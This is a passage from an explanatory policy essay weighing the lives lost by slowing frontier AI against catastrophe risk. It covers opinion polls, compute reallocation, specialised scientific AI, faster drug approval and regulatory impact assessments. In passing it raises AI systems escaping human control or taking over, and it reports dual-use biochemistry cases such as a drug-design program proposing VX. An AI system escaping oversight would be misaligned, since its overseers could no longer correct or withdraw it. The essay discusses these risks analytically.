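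Opinion looks different outside the United States. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents a Gallup survey of about 1,000 adults in each of 37 countries. Positive emotions about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of them (Cave, *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*). On average, 72% felt curious, happy or excited, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. More than 90% of people in China and Vietnam expected AI to make daily life mostly better.

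The two newspaper reports differ on the American result. Cave writes that only 36% of Americans saw AI as mostly helpful, whereas ABC Color reports that 36% expected it not to benefit people in their country. Both rank the United States among the most pessimistic countries.

We can't infer from this survey that the rest of the world wants faster AI. ABC Color lists its five subjects as emotions, awareness, use, expected impact and trust, not pace. People can be optimistic about AI and still want slower development, as the American answers about medicine show. Gallup also asked about AI's future impact only if people had heard of AI. In Malawi that would be roughly 120 people out of 1,000, which gives a margin of error of about nine points. Gallup partnered on the survey with Microsoft, which sells AI (Lau and Nugroho, 2026, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*).

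### A patient who would rather wait

None of these polls reports separate answers from people who are seriously ill. But Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who is at high risk of cancer, explains her own choice in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (June 2026). She learned at 20 that she carried a mutation that made breast, ovarian and other cancers very likely. She already dreamed of using AI to detect cancer, and went on to a career in the field.

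Pierson expects AI to help medical research but doubts that it will cure cancer soon enough to outweigh the dangers of rushing, according to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), a summary of the essay. She points to the need for clinical trials, the limited supply of biological data, and ethical limits on what researchers can try on people.

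The obvious criticism is that she can accept the risk of cancer for herself but not on behalf of others. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, and many of them don't have the time she may have. Her essay is good evidence that someone can have a strong personal interest in a cure and still want AI to slow down, but it isn't evidence of how many patients agree with her.

Applying Bostrom's formula to someone in her position would lead to similar advice. If a mutation raised a 35-year-old's yearly chance of dying to 1%, several times the normal rate, and the risk of catastrophe started at 50% and fell with *k* = 0.1, the formula implies she should wait about 18 years, until that risk was between 8 and 9%. For a patient whose cancer had a 30% chance of killing them each year, it implies launching immediately.

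But that advice assumes the cure would be available as soon as the launch succeeded. If Pierson is right about the obstacles, a patient with a year or two to live would gain very little from an earlier launch, because the drug would still be in trials when they died.

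## Can the benefits be had without faster progress at the frontier?

Pierson would rather risk cancer than see companies rush AI. Patients like her would lose less by waiting if they could get more of the promised benefits without a more powerful general model. People have suggested four ways to deliver those benefits: using today's models more widely, giving users more computing power, building specialised scientific AI, and approving new drugs faster.

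### Using the models we already have

Rodriguez claims that today's models could transform science, medicine and the economy even if nobody built stronger ones. The best evidence for this is how little most organisations do with them. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025. But the use of AI agents was below 10% in almost every business function, and generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours. Companies still have to connect models to their own data, train staff and reorganise work. Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors.

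Many uses don't need the best model. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta's Muse* describes a personal assistant from Meta that works well on models below the frontier. Meta charges $1.25 for Muse Spark to read a million tokens (words or parts of words), while OpenAI charges $10 for Astra. Frontier models' share of AI spending fell from 53% to 45% during August 2026, but that is only one month, and the share has risen and fallen before.

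This evidence supports Rodriguez's claim about the economy better than her claim about medicine. A hospital could use today's models to find people with untreated hepatitis C and treat them with existing pills. But most of the cures on Amodei's list depend on discoveries that nobody has yet made with any model.

The National argues that a slowdown would give businesses time to catch up. But businesses can already adopt today's models, so a slowdown would speed adoption only if they are holding back because they expect something better soon. It could also delay adoption, because a more capable model might need less preparation before a company could use it.

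Developers could also keep improving the software around a fixed model, for example by giving it better tools or letting several copies work together. This would bring more benefits without new training, but it could make the model better at hacking.

### Moving computing power from research to users

Wider use of AI requires computing power that AI companies also want for building their next models. As an alternative to a coordinated slowdown, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta recommended devoting "the significant majority of compute" to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown*, 2026). He said Meta had already made this commitment (Business Standard, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

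Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in Townhall that every frontier developer should use at least 75% of its computing power to serve businesses, researchers and the public. He says that by "one estimate" they now use less than 40% this way, but doesn't name the source.

That figure looks slightly low for 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and use in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that most of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 went to research and training. It also estimates that customers who reached Claude through other companies' cloud services brought in 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from use and took up about 10% of its computing power. If the computing power they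 used was proportional to the revenue they brought in, all use of Claude took up 40–50% of the total. Neither estimate covers 2026 or other developers, so Thayer's figure may still be right for the industry as a whole.

But he is wrong to treat all the rest as part of a race towards self-improvement. Companies also use computing power for safety research and detecting misuse, and some of their machines are idle.

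A 75% share would limit research less than it seems to, because the total is growing so fast. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. Suppose a company has 100 units, divides them evenly between users and research, and quadruples the total every year. The table shows how much its researchers would have if it kept this division or gave users 75%. In the last row, the extra customers bring in enough money for the total to grow fivefold each year instead. (The figures are invented.)

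| Policy | Research computing power at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half to users | 50 | 200 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 75% to users | 25 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 75% to users, with faster growth | 25 | 125 | 625 | 3,125 |

If total computing power keeps growing at the same rate, users immediately get 50% more of it than they would have had, and researchers stay six months behind where they would have been. This is a fairly good outcome for anyone who wants both wider use and a short delay. But if revenue from users pays for faster growth, the delay almost disappears within three years. Limiting the amount of computing power used for research, rather than its share of the total, would prevent this.

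Zuckerberg does not seem to want such a limit. According to the newsletter Sources, he assumes that every competitive developer will have to spend heavily on self-improvement or fall behind, and he wants to build enough computing capacity to do that while using most of it to serve people. His pledge also depends on what counts as serving people. Epoch AI guesses that Meta's AI laboratory uses about half of the company's computing power. If Meta counted the systems that recommend posts and adverts as serving people, it could keep the pledge even if the laboratory spent nearly all of its share on research.

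Other proposals would restrict research much more. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests giving at least 70% of compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research that companies must publish, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by about a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. The AI Futures Project adds that a fixed cap causes most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak, but extra time would be more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research.

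Thayer expects the outside evaluators now joining AI companies to check the shares without a new agency, which looks optimistic. Dean and Larsen argue companies could evade a basic audit, though they think stronger checks could limit the error to about 6%. A company could also serve customers and then train its next model on their conversations. Even honest companies would have to decide which work improves capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, because wrongly exempting them would do more harm.

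There would be plenty of demand for the extra computing power. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI models' output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. But many of the buyers may be programmers, so Thayer also wants the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to science, to cure cancer before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He calls this "very doable" and notes that developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing power to the programme.

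Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $2.4 billion is about three weeks of that spending. Developers could afford to give much more, but more computing power would not make Thayer's deadline realistic. Approval usually takes several years, so almost any cancer drug that reaches patients by 2029 must already be in trials.

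Serving more users also does nothing by itself to make AI safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the opposite policy, in which companies move computing power from customers to safety research. If AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, this policy reduces the chance to 51%, within one percentage point of the best policy tested that also cuts capabilities research. Today's customers get less service, but more capable models and any cures they bring are not delayed. The result depends on how much safety research can achieve, which nobody has measured, but it suggests that it may be better to give up current use of AI than its future benefits.

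### AI built for one scientific job

Specialised systems could advance science without making general models more capable. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, presented in 2020, predicts it from the order of the molecules in the chain, which it compares with related proteins in other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

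DeepMind and its partners have since published more than 200 million predicted structures. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. The biochemist David Baker and his colleagues instead design new proteins for a chosen purpose. In 2025, they reported designs that protected mice from deadly toxins in snake venom. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper.

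Drug developers already use AlphaFold's predicted protein structures. Insilico Medicine used one to find a compound that binds to a protein linked to liver cancer. The search took 30 days, and the company's chemists made only seven compounds. But the compound was a starting point for a drug, and no approved medicine has come from it.

Specialised AI for materials is at an even earlier stage. In 2023, DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about 380,000 stable crystals that might be useful in batteries or electronics. A robotic laboratory in California then reported making 41 new materials in 17 days, but other chemists disputed whether any of them were new.

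A slowdown at the frontier need not affect systems like AlphaFold 2. DeepMind trained it in a few weeks with the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips, whereas OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. AlphaFold 2 also can't break out of a test environment, because it only predicts protein shapes.

Specialised systems are limited mainly by their data. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out over decades. No comparable collection shows which protein to block to cure Alzheimer's disease, yet finding better targets would get many more drugs through trials than designing better molecules alone. A general model could read the research, propose an experiment, use AlphaFold as one of its tools and learn from the result, which is much closer to what Amodei expects powerful AI to do.

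In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg writes that open models of proteins and cells from Biohub, a research organisation he founded with his wife, are already helping scientists design drugs. He now expects scientists to cure or prevent all diseases much sooner than the end of the century, the couple's original target date. Protein models could contribute to that, but they are weak evidence that specialised systems could achieve it alone.

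Biological tools can also be dangerous. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had reversed a drug-design program so that it looked for poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, the program proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists did not make any of these molecules, and producing such a chemical is much harder than designing it. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign known toxins to evade the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. After an update, the software caught most of the redesigned versions, but not all.

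These tools can contribute to an attack only if someone who wants to do harm has the skill to turn a design into a weapon. Choosing them over general models therefore reduces the risk of losing control of AI much more than the risk of misuse. Governments can also act directly against misuse by screening DNA orders and restricting access to the most dangerous tools, which would leave most medical research unaffected.

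### Faster approval for what AI discovers

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei argues for stricter regulation of AI models and more flexible regulation of the medicines they help to discover. He wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models, and governments to be able to block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. His reason is that AI quickly creates dangers that nobody has experience of handling. Drug regulators, by contrast, designed their procedures for a slower flow of drugs that often fail or cause harm, and he expects AI to produce more drugs that work better.

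Mistakes with AI can also be harder to correct than mistakes with drugs. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug, although some patients may already have suffered, but an AI system that has escaped human control may be impossible to withdraw.

Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods, so that companies can use each method as soon as it works. His suggestions include:

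- *Simulated toxicology*, in which AI predicts whether a compound is poisonous and replaces some tests on animals.
- *Synthetic control groups*, in which patient records or simulations stand in for some of the people who would otherwise take a placebo.
- *Surrogate endpoints*, which are early measurements that predict a later outcome. Amodei thinks they would be especially useful for ageing and brain diseases, where the outcome can take years to appear.

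Suppose a trial needs 600 patients, half of them on a placebo, and takes 16 months to recruit them. If a synthetic group built from older patient records replaced half of the placebo patients, the trial would need only 450 people and could recruit them in 12 months. But the patients in the records must match those in the trial. If 50% of today's patients recover without the drug, but only 40% did in the older records, a useless drug will seem to help one patient in ten.

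Relying on surrogate endpoints to judge drugs has sometimes saved lives and sometimes led to deaths. In the 1990s, measuring HIV in patients' blood let regulators approve effective drugs without waiting to count deaths. In the 1980s, however, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that this would prevent deaths. When researchers tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking the placebo. In 2021, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein from patients' brains, although two large trials had conflicting results on whether it slowed their decline. Its maker abandoned the drug in 2024.

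Amodei says he doesn't want "a crop of snake-oil drugs". Whether looser tests would produce one depends on what share of the drugs being tested work. Suppose a strict final test and a looser one both pass 90% of the drugs that work, but the strict test passes 2.5% of the useless ones and the looser test passes 10%.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Share of approved drugs that work, strict test | Share of approved drugs that work, looser test |
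|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 50% |
| 30% | 94% | 79% |
| 50% | 97% | 90% |

If 10% of drugs work today, AI would have to roughly triple that share before drugs that passed the looser test were as reliable as those that pass the strict test now. AI has not clearly improved success rates in phase 2, so regulators don't yet have good reason to lower their standards for AI drugs in general. Writing the conditions in advance is a much safer reform, as long as regulators check each method against results in real patients before relying on it.

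Faster approval would help patients whatever the pace of AI. If a slowdown in AI delayed a drug's discovery by a year and reform shortened its trials by a year, patients would get the drug on the original date. But with the reform and no slowdown, they would get it a year earlier, so the slowdown would still have delayed their treatment by a year.

Reform could even increase the harm from slower AI. While trial places are scarce, delaying an AI that only proposes more drugs may not harm patients, as in the earlier example. If reform ended the shortage, patients would be better off overall, but they would lose more from the same delay.

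## How do governments count lost benefits when they assess AI rules?

In the United States and the European Union, officials who propose a major rule usually have to first publish a *regulatory impact assessment*, an estimate of the rule's costs and benefits. For AI rules, they have estimated in detail what companies would pay to comply, but have made much less effort to estimate *forgone benefits*, the benefits that a rule prevents or delays.

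### How an assessment works

Suppose a government wants independent experts to test every new AI diagnostic tool before hospitals use it. Assessors would go through seven steps (the figures are invented):

1. *Baseline.* They describe what would happen without the rule. Hospitals would buy 400 new tools a year and have 200 of them tested anyway, so the rule adds only 200 tests.
2. *Options.* They compare the rule with alternatives, such as a voluntary label or tests for only the riskiest tools.
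3. *Compliance costs.* Each test costs $500,000, so the rule costs $100 million a year.
4. *Benefits.* The tests prevent 30 deaths a year. At $13 million a life, this is worth $390 million.
5. *Forgone benefits.* Once hospitals use them, the 200 tools save 100 lives a year. Testing delays them by three months, so 25 people die who would have lived, a loss of $325 million.
6. *Discounting.* They count later effects for less. Here everything happens within a year or so, so this step changes little.
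7. *Uncertainty.* They vary the figures they are least sure of.

The rule seems to make society $290 million a year better off until the fifth step is included, which changes the result to a $35 million loss. If testing took two months instead of three, the rule would be worthwhile even with that step included.

The $13 million reflects how much extra pay people accept for small risks of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,300 a year for a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death, employers pay $13 million in total for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $13.2 million for 2023.

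US agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB (2023) replaced the 2003 version with one that was due to cover most final rules from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). In January 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14192, which required OMB to bring back the 2003 version, so agencies are using it again.

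The two versions differ most in how they value future effects. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, agencies used discount rates of 3% and 7% under the 2003 text and 2% under its replacement, with still lower rates for the distant future. Saving 10,000 lives in 30 years with a new treatment would be worth $72 billion today at 2%, $54 billion at 3% and $17 billion at 7%. A high rate reduces the weight given to both distant cures and distant catastrophes, but it hardly affects the compliance costs that companies pay at the start.

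Under the 2003 text, agencies should also count new harms that a rule causes, called countervailing risks. Deaths from delayed treatment qualify. But agencies focus on US residents and report effects on other countries separately. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so the main total leaves out most of the people who would miss a cure or die in a global catastrophe.

The EU's Better Regulation guidelines, which the Commission revised in 2021, require similar steps and recommend a discount rate of 3%. A Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks each draft assessment.

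### The EU's AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it compared five options, from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for every AI system. It chose mandatory rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, and voluntary codes of conduct for everything else.

European Commission staff estimated that checking data, keeping records and informing users would cost a developer about €10,000 per system. Developers would do some of this anyway, so the extra cost would be €6,000–7,000, about 4–5% of the price of developing an average system. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts the total at €100–500 million by 2025, assuming that 5–15% of AI applications are high-risk. Checking that companies had complied would add about €100 million.

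The Center for Data Innovation, part of the US think tank ITIF, estimated that the AI Act would cost more than €30 billion. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), a reply from the team that did the Commission's supporting study, called this a gross exaggeration. The table starts from the Center's figure and changes one assumption at a time, using the larger of the Commission's two forecasts of AI investment.

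| Assumption | Compliance cost |
|---|---|
| 17% of all EU investment in AI from 2021 to 2025 | €31 billion |
| The same, but only for the 10% of AI that is high-risk | €3.1 billion |
| The same, but 4–5% of investment instead of 17% | €0.7–0.9 billion |
| The same, but for 2025 alone | €0.3 billion |

CEPS is right about the first and largest correction, because the main duties apply only to high-risk systems. The reduction from 17% to 4–5% is more debatable. The 17% includes the cost of making a system robust and of having people oversee it. The Commission left out robustness because companies have to make their products work anyway, and oversight because its cost falls mainly on users. Haataja and Bryson (2021) noted in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission had excluded some cost categories that its own supporting study included.

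The Commission also left out the cost of a new quality management system, which CEPS put at €193,000–330,000. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had one. A small company without one might have to pay more than the €174,000 of value that an average small or medium-sized European business adds in a year. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022), then a member of the European Parliament, disputed the estimate that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk and asked for a substitute assessment.

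Neither ITIF's total nor the Commission's includes the value of products that companies would never build because of the rules. ITIF (2021) mentioned deterred investment, slower adoption of digital technology and entrepreneurs leaving Europe, but excluded them as unquantifiable. The Commission wrote that compliance costs would make AI projects less attractive, while greater public trust would increase demand. The effect on innovation would depend on the balance between the two, which the Commission didn't estimate.

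It did accept a "theoretical risk" that companies could not sell some high-risk products profitably in the EU, though it thought this very unlikely. Its example was recruitment software that would be profitable only if the developer didn't have to stop it discriminating against women. Few people would object to losing that software, but a harder case would be a small company that had built a good tool for finding tumours and couldn't afford to comply.

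The Commission also expected people to lose benefits if it did nothing, because it feared that untrustworthy products would cause a backlash against all AI. It cited a forecast that companies adopting AI quickly would gain about 122% in economic value by 2030, but did not use it to estimate what Europe would lose if the rules slowed adoption.

The tables attached to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) also list the Act's benefits, "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" and "more beneficial applications", as "not quantifiable". The Board rejected the first draft, partly because it was unclear whether the costs would keep small companies out of the market. It approved the second but still asked for the sources of the cost figures. The Board did not ask in either opinion for an estimate of the benefits people would lose if useful products were delayed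 or never released.

The assessment also came out 19 months before ChatGPT. Legislators later added duties for general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, so the 2021 figures don't cover the rules that matter most to the pace of frontier AI.

### The Omnibus and California

The EU has since postponed parts of the Act. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article, the change took effect on 27 July and delayed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

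The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to member states, promises businesses €5 billion in administrative savings by 2029. That total also covers changes to data and cybersecurity rules, so it overstates what the AI changes alone would save. The Commission also projects savings of up to €150 billion a year from digital "business wallets", but only if every company adopts them.

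The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, calls the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided. The charge of one-sidedness is fair, because postponing a safety rule also postpones any protection it would have given people. The Commission had never put a value on that protection, and a total of administrative savings leaves out the loss of it. A government can therefore overlook lost benefits when it relaxes a rule as well as when it adopts one.

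Companies had good reasons to want more time. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards and guidance were missing and some countries had appointed authorities late. The 2021 assessment had assumed that standards would keep costs down.

California's rules for automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making, Risk Assessments*. They cover significant decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, and are part of a package that also requires privacy risk assessments and cybersecurity audits.

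California agencies must describe "all costs and all benefits" of a major rule on a form, the California Department of Finance's *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024). In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) assessed a package of rules for the state's privacy agency, including rules on automated decisions. Their best-known figure is a first-year cost of about $3.5 billion for roughly 52,000 businesses, or $67,000 each. The benefits they gave a dollar value came mainly from preventing cybercrime, so those estimates are little help in judging whether the automated-decision rules were worthwhile.

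CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, argued that the California Privacy Protection Agency's draft exceeded the agency's powers and would harm consumers. In a comment the agency published (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025), real estate agents warned that audits and risk assessments could cost each business tens of thousands of dollars or more, and that consumers would end up paying.

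State law also requires assessors to consider incentives for innovation, but that is different from estimating which services people would lose. Compliance costs don't measure those losses either. A lender that stops using AI to avoid the rules has no compliance costs, and a rule so strict that everyone stops has a total compliance cost of zero, even though customers may lose cheaper or fairer loans.

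### What happened when economists counted missing drugs

Economists' most serious attempts to measure lost benefits have been in medicine. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

After the 1962 law, the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year to about 16. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used the pattern before 1962 to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He valued each missing drug at the difference between what earlier patients would have been willing to pay for a new drug and what they actually paid. He then subtracted what patients saved by buying fewer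 useless drugs. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on Americans' total spending on drugs.

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared which new drugs were available in the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. This gap became known as the *drug lag*. He later estimated that practolol, a heart medicine sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year.

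Critics replied that fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If British companies faced the same scientific difficulties but looser rules, US regulation explains a halving of research productivity, and the remaining threefold fall had other causes.

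Peltzman had also used sales to judge how many drugs were useless, reasoning that doctors would stop prescribing a drug that didn't work. But doctors can't easily tell whether a drug works, because many patients recover anyway. When the FDA reviewed drugs approved before 1962, it eventually found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective, or about 30%.

Practolol turned out to damage patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. The delay protected Americans from these injuries. But later trials showed that safer drugs of the same type prevented deaths after heart attacks, so the delay also did harm.

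A 1992 law that sped up drug reviews let researchers compare the harm from delaying good drugs with the harm from approving unsafe ones. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000–310,000 life-years from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew. Researchers can therefore estimate forgone benefits well for drugs that already exist. Estimating the cures lost to an AI rule would be much harder, because nobody knows what those cures would have been. If a pause covered the whole world, researchers would also have no unaffected country to use as a comparison, as Wardell used Britain when he studied the United States.

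### Why it is hard to see who dies from a delay

Doctors could trace thalidomide's victims because the malformations it caused were otherwise very rare, and a cluster of cases pointed to an unusual cause. By contrast, more than 700,000 Americans a year died of heart disease in the early 1970s. A missing drug that could have saved 10,000 of them would have reduced that total by less than 1.5%. No doctor could have said which patients it would have saved, and their families would have had no reason to blame a regulator.

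Officials have more to fear from approving a bad product than from delaying a good one. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who refused to approve thalidomide.

Patients can sometimes draw attention to a delay. In 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew that they were ill and which drugs they wanted, but someone who will develop Alzheimer's disease in 2040 can't demand a treatment that no one has discovered.

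The people a rule saves are as hard to identify as the people harmed by the delay it causes. Thousands of Americans may have been born healthy because Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, and none of them can know it. If an AI rule prevented a catastrophe, nobody would see that it had, and companies would still complain about what it cost. Because neither group can be identified, it makes sense to estimate deaths on both sides, but this doesn't show which number is larger.

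### Pricing a rule against catastrophe

Suppose an AI rule costs companies $1 billion a year and might prevent a catastrophe that would kill a million people. At $13 million a life, those deaths would be a loss of $13 trillion. The rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe by

$1 billion ÷ $13 trillion = 1 in 13,000

Now suppose it also holds up medical research, so that each year 10,000 people die whom new treatments would have saved. That adds $130 billion to the yearly cost, and the rule must cut the chance of catastrophe by

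$131 billion ÷ $13 trillion = about 1 in 100

The compliance cost hardly matters any more, and neither does the value we put on a life, because the comparison is essentially between 10,000 deaths a year and a chance of a million deaths.

An assessor who left out the treatments would be making a large mistake if the rule delayed them. But nobody has discovered these treatments, so counting all 10,000 lives as certain would overstate the loss. The table also includes a middle case, with a 5% chance that the rule delays treatments on this scale.

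| How the assessor counts delayed treatments | Cut needed if the catastrophe kills 10,000 | If it kills 1 million | If it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 1 in 130 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 107 million |
| Treats them as 5% likely | 1 in 17 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 14 million |
| Treats them as certain | No cut is enough | 1 in 100 | 1 in 810,000 |

The assessor must also ask whether the loss recurs every year. If the rule stays in force for ten years but delays only one group of treatments by one year, the delay causes 10,000 deaths in total, an average of 1,000 a year. The cut needed to prevent a million deaths is then about 1 in 930.

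Leaving out the risk of catastrophe would be just as serious. Nobody has data on how often AI kills a million people, so an assessor may just write "not quantifiable." In a table where the costs are in dollars, readers can easily mistake that entry for zero.

The US Environmental Protection Agency did something similar with air pollution. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, it stopped putting a dollar value on avoided health harms because it thought such figures suggested too much certainty, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The agency would still report how far emissions fell. Its worry about false precision is reasonable, but a range of values would show the uncertainty while keeping the benefit in the comparison with costs.

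Other US policies limit new rules regardless of their benefits. The Department of Transportation must now identify at least ten existing burdens to revoke for each new significant rule, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). Under such a requirement, the minimum number of repeals is the same whether a new rule might prevent ten deaths or a million.

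### Better ways to handle the guesses

*Break-even analysis*, the method used in the example, is useful because it doesn't require an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends a similar calculation when agencies can't put a value on important effects. The US Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for security rules because it can't reliably predict terrorist attacks.

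The result still has to be plausible. A rule can't remove more risk than exists, so if the yearly chance of the million-death catastrophe is 1 in 200, no rule could reduce it by 1 in 100. But someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 100 could easily believe that a good rule would reduce it by 1 in 13,000, which is less than a hundredth of the risk.

Using a range for each estimate shows which guesses matter most. Suppose a rule would cut the chance of catastrophe by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, and would cause between zero and 10,000 deaths a year by delaying treatment. The rule's net effect would be between a gain of $12 billion and a loss of $131 billion a year. Uncertainty about treatments accounts for $130 billion of that range, and uncertainty about safety for only about $13 billion. Before adopting the rule, the government should find out whether the rule would hold up medical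 research, or exempt that research from the parts that cause delay.

Assessors should also apply the same standard of evidence to deaths that future AI might prevent and to deaths it might cause.

Review clauses let governments correct a bad guess, which preserves some of the option value of waiting to learn more. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission planned to evaluate the law five years after it began to apply. That is slow, given how much AI changed in the 19 months after the assessment.

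A review is also of little use without evidence. From the first day of a rule, regulators could record which products companies withdrew, how many months approval delayed each product, and which incidents the rule helped to prevent. They could also compare release dates between countries, as Wardell did for drugs. Google's chatbot Bard, for example, reached the EU in July 2023, two months after most other countries, because of questions about data protection. That delay probably did little harm, but regulators could use the same records to check whether Europeans were also waiting for AI that could save lives.
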